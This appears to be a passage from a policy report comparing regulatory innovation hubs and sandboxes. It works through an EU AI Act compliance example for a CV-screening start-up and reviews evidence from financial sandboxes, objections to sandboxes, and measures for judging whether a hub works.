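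On 9 September 2026, the Commission separately proposed a Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in other fields, alongside a new European Innovation Act. The Commission describes the Recommendation as a common framework for areas that EU law does not yet cover, according to text reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU legislation. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) considers it more than administrative coordination, calling it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification".

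Member states agreed on the Recommendation's common principles on 4 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under these principles, governments should keep the administrative burden low, and sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific rules. The Recommendation is not binding and does not change the deadline for AI sandboxes or the protection from fines.

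### A start-up with a CV-screening tool

Suppose a start-up with 12 employees is building a tool that reads job applications. One feature turns each CV into a standard table of qualifications and dates, and another ranks the applicants. The start-up uses another company's language model and wants to train the tool further on old applications that its customers have kept. It has until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

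The founders begin with the compliance checker. The Act lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so the checker should show that the ranking feature brings detailed duties. The founders will then know they need to plan for the Act, but they may still not know what happens if they sell the table-making feature as a separate product.

The founders send that question to the Service Desk. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people. Turning CVs into tables might qualify, while ranking applicants almost certainly would not. A central desk is a sensible place to ask because this is a question of general interpretation. The founders would learn how the Commission's experts read the exemption, but their national authority could still disagree. If they rely on the exemption, they must write down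 their reasoning before launch, register the product in the EU's database and show the authority their assessment if it asks.

Next, the founders take the details of their product to their national desk. They ask who will supervise it, what evidence that authority expects and whether they can train on the old applications. The desk should consult the data protection authority about the training data. The founders also want to check whether the ranking disadvantages applicants from ethnic minorities, which may require sensitive data. A new Article 4a allows the use of such data where strictly necessary, under conditions that include tight security, deletion and no sharing. The desk can explain these conditions, and the start-up can rely on the article without joining a sandbox.

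By now the founders should know what the authority expects, but they still don't know whether the tool ranks people fairly, and they have no protection if the advice proves wrong. A sandbox could help with both. The start-up might agree a plan to run the tool alongside human recruiters on real vacancies, with the recruiters making every decision, and compare which groups the tool and the recruiters favour. The exit report would give the start-up evidence to show the authority and customers. If the data protection authority took part, the protection from fines could also cover data protection law.

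Even in the sandbox, the start-up would need another legal basis for training on the old applications, because recruitment is not among the five areas in which Article 59 allows the reuse of personal data. A tool for public employers might count as improving public administration, but the founders should get the authority's view before relying on that. They would also remain liable to anyone the test harmed and would still have to carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

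Timing may be the hardest part. If the start-up's country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, only four months will remain before the duties apply, and in some European financial sandboxes the application alone takes longer than that. The founders should check the list of planned and existing sandboxes that the AI Office must publish, and contact the national authority well before its sandbox opens. If they can't get a place in time, Article 60 lets them test a high-risk system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. They would need to follow that article's requirements for a testing plan and safeguards, and would not have the sandbox's protection from fines.

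They could also launch before 2 December 2027. The high-risk duties would then apply only if they significantly changed the tool's design after that date. But public authorities that use such tools, and the companies that provide them, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that regularly retrains its model should ask the national desk what counts as a significant change before it plans a launch around this exception.

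## Choosing between a hub and a sandbox, and judging the result

The CV-screening start-up had legal questions that a service desk could answer and a question about fairness that only a test could settle. Other firms, and the regulators they approach, can also choose between a hub and a sandbox by working out what is stopping the firm from launching.

### Start from the obstacle

A firm that doesn't know what the law requires should go to a hub. A hub is usually suitable if a well-informed official could answer the firm's question from a written description of the product. Some firms take such questions to a sandbox instead. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) describe a firm that used Spain's sandbox to test a platform on which companies in the same group could offset what they owed each other and settle the balance in digital tokens. After the tests, the Bank of Spain concluded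 that the service was a money transfer, so the firm would need a payment licence before launch. The tests may have revealed details that mattered, but whether an activity needs a licence is among the most common questions firms ask hubs.

If nobody knows how a product will work in practice, someone has to test it. In Lithuania, a firm tested insurance in which members form groups, pool their money, decide on each other's claims and get back any money left over. The tests indicated that consumers might benefit and that the normal licensing requirements would be an unreasonable barrier. The Bank of Lithuania then issued guidelines with conditions better suited to the risk.

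Firms can run many tests on their own, such as checking a credit-scoring model against old loans. Supervision by a regulator is worth the trouble when a live test could hurt people or when the regulator needs to see the results for itself.

If a clear rule forbids the product, a hub can only confirm that. The firm needs a waiver or a change in the law, and a sandbox helps only if the regulator has the power to relax the rule. Malaysia provides an example, described in *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group, which advises the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance. Malaysian law required identity checks in person, which made it hard to open accounts online. The central bank let WorldRemit, a British money transfer company, try remote checks in its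 sandbox. The bank was satisfied with the results and changed the rule to let such companies verify customers by selfie.

A test made sense in Malaysia because it could provide evidence on whether remote checks were good enough. A regulator that already has such evidence can change the rule without a test. The ESAs mention one case in which a change to money-laundering rules replaced a sandbox test.

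### Then weigh numbers, staff and risk

A regulator planning a service can count its recent enquiries by the obstacle each firm faced. If 30 firms are stuck on the same legal question, one published answer will help more of them than a test would. If only two or three firms a year need live testing, the regulator may be able to handle them case by case without a permanent sandbox.

Singapore's central bank gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox, according to the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF. Forty applied, and about 30 of those later withdrew or went ahead without a sandbox, leaving only about ten. Some of those that withdrew may have given up. Many regulators never do this kind of count. Anecdotal evidence suggested that about a quarter of regulators had launched sandboxes without first assessing feasibility, demand or likely results.

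Staff numbers also limit the choice. Two or three people can open a small hub, but a sandbox needs more. One sandbox had little impact because it had only one full-time employee.

Risk to the public can outweigh both considerations. For example, a faulty credit-scoring model could shut thousands of people out of borrowing, and knowing which licence the firm needs doesn't make the model safe to launch. A supervised test with a cap on customers may be worth its cost even for one firm.

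Sometimes neither a hub nor a sandbox is the right tool. A regulator that wants to lower barriers for small firms in general could introduce lighter licensing rules for low-risk business, which would help every eligible firm, not only those admitted to a scheme.

### Using a hub and a sandbox in sequence

Italy's Fintech Channel and Milano Hub work alongside a Regulatory Sandbox, which allows tests in a real but controlled environment. Staff at the Channel help eligible firms apply to the other two. If the credit-scoring start-up were Italian, it could ask the Channel about its licence, develop its prototype with the Milano Hub and enter the sandbox only when it was ready to score real borrowers. If the Channel's answer solved its problem, it could skip the other two.

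Other countries use their hubs in a similar way. Staff judge whether a product suits the sandbox and help the firm prepare its documents. One company with a biometric tool for signing up customers went to a hub first and then applied to the sandbox for a deeper analysis.

Having firms talk to the hub first should save sandbox staff some work. Authorities told the ESAs that many sandbox applications fail the entry criteria, that some would suit a hub better, and that firms often struggle to write a concrete testing plan. A short conversation at the hub could catch these problems before anyone starts a formal assessment. After a sandbox test, the hub should also use what the regulator learned to answer the next firm with a similar product. The Bank of Lithuania shared such lessons with a whole market through its insurance guidelines.

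### The case for opening a hub first

*Building Fintech Ecosystems* (Buckley, Arner and colleagues, 2020) argues that financial regulators should put their resources into effective hubs, which may include a sandbox. Sandboxes cost a lot, sometimes need new legislation and require close risk management. They also work less well without a hub, while a hub can bring substantial benefits on its own.

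After interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts, the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF similarly found that regulators could settle most of the legal questions from sandbox tests without a live test. The table lists their figures alongside the five months the FCA took to set up its own hub.

| | Innovation hub | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Five months at the FCA | At least six months in advanced economies; 18 months and still unfinished in one developing economy |
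| Staff | Two or three to start, more if demand grows | Three full-time in Sierra Leone, ten at one regulator in an advanced economy |
| Firms reached by about 2019 | More than 600 in the UK, about 600 in the Netherlands, more than 500 in Singapore | About 100 worldwide |

The sandbox that took 18 months also required about six days from each of 10 to 15 senior managers, plus a three-day workshop for 18 staff. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

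Counting the firms reached makes hubs look better than they are, because a single meeting can count as contact, while a sandbox firm gets months of attention. Spending is even harder to compare. *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*, from the financial inclusion organization CGAP, reports budgets from $25,000 to more than $1 million and teams of one to 25 full-time staff, but only some regulators included salaries in their budgets. The CGAP and World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) received responses from 31 of the 62 regulators contacted, and covered hubs and accelerators as well as sandboxes.

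Hubs are therefore quicker to open and reach more firms, but these figures don't show that a useful answer from a hub costs less than a useful sandbox test. The UK's joint pilot cost about £63,000 per organisation helped. Cheap hubs can also give poor advice. Innovators in one country told the UNSGSA researchers that their regulator didn't understand the technology well enough to help them.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, gives further reasons why firms might avoid AI sandboxes. The AI Act's sandboxes cannot relax legal rules, and finishing one creates no presumption that the system complies. Firms may find the EU's harmonised technical standards a more direct route to compliance, and they may also worry about confidentiality in a sandbox. EU countries must provide a sandbox anyway, so their choice is how to divide specialists between it and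 the query channel.

### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox produces evidence from real use, which a hub's advice cannot replace. Regulators can watch the product closely, and some have joined a firm's blockchain network as observers during a test. They can also require firms to protect the people involved. Every financial sandbox in the ESAs' survey required a clear plan for how the firm would treat customers when the test ended, and every authority could stop a test if the firm broke the test's terms. Under the AI Act, sandbox participants can also gain protection from fines, which a hub cannot offer.

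Close contact can help with legal questions too. In a Norwegian sandbox, a firm tested a system for banks to share customer data to meet anti-money-laundering rules. The law allowed some sharing, but it was unclear how much. The firm said afterwards that the sandbox had helped it understand the requirements and solve problems, and that it valued the data protection authority's contribution.

The most direct evidence that sandboxes help firms comes from a study by Giulio Cornelli and co-authors, economists at the Bank for International Settlements. They examined British sandbox firms' access to capital, survival and patents, and concluded that sandboxes help young financial technology firms raise capital and innovate, according to Hilary Allen's summary in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025). Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo also found that sandboxes helped such firms attract venture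 capital.

Cornelli and co-authors think sandboxes may attract funding by reducing legal uncertainty and giving investors better information, but they don't rule out that selection serves as "a stamp of approval". A hub might achieve much of the same effect for less money if legal uncertainty is the main obstacle. But if investors are relying on the regulator's choice of firms, a hub that bans publicity will not reproduce the effect, and arguably shouldn't try to. Cornelli and co-authors also caution that more funding for participants does not prove that sandboxes benefit society overall.

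Cross-border tests have gone badly. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, invited applications in October 2020 from firms that wanted to test in several countries. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two led to live tests. Applicants had to meet the criteria of every country they chose, and the lead regulators had to coordinate 23 authorities. An EU framework for cross-border tests, set up in 2021, had attracted no firms by late 2023. The ESAs think this is partly because financial firms licensed in one EU country can already operate in others. These results suggest that coordinating regulators is difficult, and coordination also slowed the UK's joint advice pilot. They provide little evidence about how well a sandbox works in one country.

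### The evidence on hubs

Much of what regulators know about hubs comes from the people who run them. The FCA's reviews of its own services report numbers of firms and describe cases such as that of Finexos. This evidence shows that firms want guidance, but not what they would have done without it.

In the ESAs' survey, 45% of authorities rated their hubs positively and another 40% very positively. Only half collected feedback from participants, and only 20% of hubs used any performance indicators. The ESAs advise caution about the ratings. A regulator may well be right that its hub is useful, but if it has never asked its users or recorded its response times, its rating mainly reflects its own opinion.

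Authorities know even less about their sandboxes. About 20% of those with one collect feedback from participants, and none had set specific measures of success. All but one still thought the benefits justified the cost.

Some hubs have led to changes that outsiders can check. The Dutch financial markets authority changed its interpretation of some rules after talking to firms through its hub, according to the UNSGSA researchers. Several European authorities learned through their hubs that firms were using insecure tools to identify customers online, and some of these authorities changed the rules. Regulators can therefore learn from a hub without running a test, but it's unclear from these cases whether the advice helped the firms, because nobody compared them with similar firms that had received none.

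### Do the objections to sandboxes also apply to hubs?

Allen, a law professor at American University, thinks regulators should be much warier of sandboxes and suggests that guidance alone may be enough to encourage innovation. The article's discussion of the limits of generative AI in 2024 and early 2025 has dated quickly, but its four main objections to sandboxes do not depend on that discussion.

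One risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts an industry's interests ahead of the public's. Allen worries most about a subtle form, where officials hear about a technology mainly from the firms selling it and come to share their outlook. Sandbox staff have also chosen the firm and want it to succeed. Hub staff have less at stake in any one firm, but they too hear mostly from industry. A hub's advice can also be harder for outsiders to examine, especially if the hub keeps its reports internal. A hub can reduce the risk by publishing its answers, having supervisors check them and asking consumer groups about recurring topics.

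Allen also argues that sandbox participants are unrepresentative. Firms that already comply, or that claim the law doesn't cover them, have no reason to apply. Hubs hear from a wider range of firms because asking a question takes less work than running a test, but only from those that choose to ask. A regulator that wants to understand the whole market also needs inspections, complaints and independent research.

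The more selective a service is, the stronger the charge that it is "picking winners". Sandboxes have few places, and the funding studies suggest that a place is valuable. A hub that answers everyone and publishes the answers gives no firm much of an advantage. But the FCA has turned away most applicants for guidance, so the objection also applies to its guidance service, if less strongly. Clear criteria and published answers would help the firms it rejects.

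The objection about weakened protection applies least to hubs. Allen cites research by Douglas Sarro on Canadian regulators that gave cryptocurrency trading platforms exemptions in sandboxes. When the platforms were due to leave, they still could not comply with the ordinary rules, and the regulators kept the exemptions rather than shut them down. A hub grants no exemptions, so its regulator does not face this choice. A hub can still do harm by wrongly telling a firm that its product falls outside the law, since customers may then lose the same protection without any testing plan or cap on customer numbers.

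This objection is also weaker against European sandboxes than Allen's general description suggests. Most European financial sandboxes keep enforcement in place, and firms in the AI Act's sandboxes stay liable for damage. But protection from fines reduces the pressure on participants, so supervisors need to be ready to stop a test.

Allen asks more broadly whether the public benefits when regulators spend money helping private firms innovate. That question applies fully to hubs, and a hub can answer it only by measuring outcomes for customers as well as firms.

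### Measures that would show a hub works

Hubs today mostly measure their activity, such as the number of firms advised, events held and reports published. One authority also tracks how long firms wait for a meeting, and another surveys how people view its approach to innovation. These indicators are easy to collect, but a hub could do well on nearly all of them while giving bad advice.

The measures below would be more informative, and a small hub could collect most of them in a spreadsheet.

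| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Full waiting time | Count the days from first contact to a usable answer, including any time before the hub accepts the question |
| Accuracy | Compare the advice with later formal decisions about the same product |
| Effect on the firm | Ask after six months what the firm changed, dropped or launched because of the advice |
| Better licence applications | Record how many are complete at the first attempt and how long decisions take |
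| Value of published answers | Count enquiries on a topic before and after publication |
| Effect on the public | Track complaints, breaches and compensation involving advised firms' products |

Many firms never receive a formal decision that would test the hub's advice, so the hub should also have a specialist answer a sample of old questions without seeing the original answers. If the specialist often disagrees with the hub's answers, the hub has a problem, even if the firms it advised are satisfied.

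To find out whether advice causes better results, a hub has to compare advised firms with similar firms that got no advice. Rejected applicants make a poor comparison group, because the hub usually rejected them for a reason that could also affect their results, such as a vague business model. A hub with more eligible applicants than it can help could choose among them by lottery and follow both groups for a year or two. A hub that answers everyone could randomly invite half the firms on a list of new companies, then compare all the invited firms with all the others.

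The main difficulty is enrolling enough firms. Suppose half of unadvised firms submit a complete licence application at the first attempt. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a lottery would need about 39 firms in each group to detect a rise to 80%, and about 390 in each to detect a rise to 60%. A hub with 50 eligible applicants a year could finish the smaller study in under two years, but the larger one would take more than 15.

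Most hubs would therefore have to pool their results. The ESAs already chair a forum where Europe's financial hubs and sandboxes share experience, and its members could agree on common measures and run a joint study. They would need to record which firms in the comparison group had read the hubs' published answers, since those firms would have received some of the advice.
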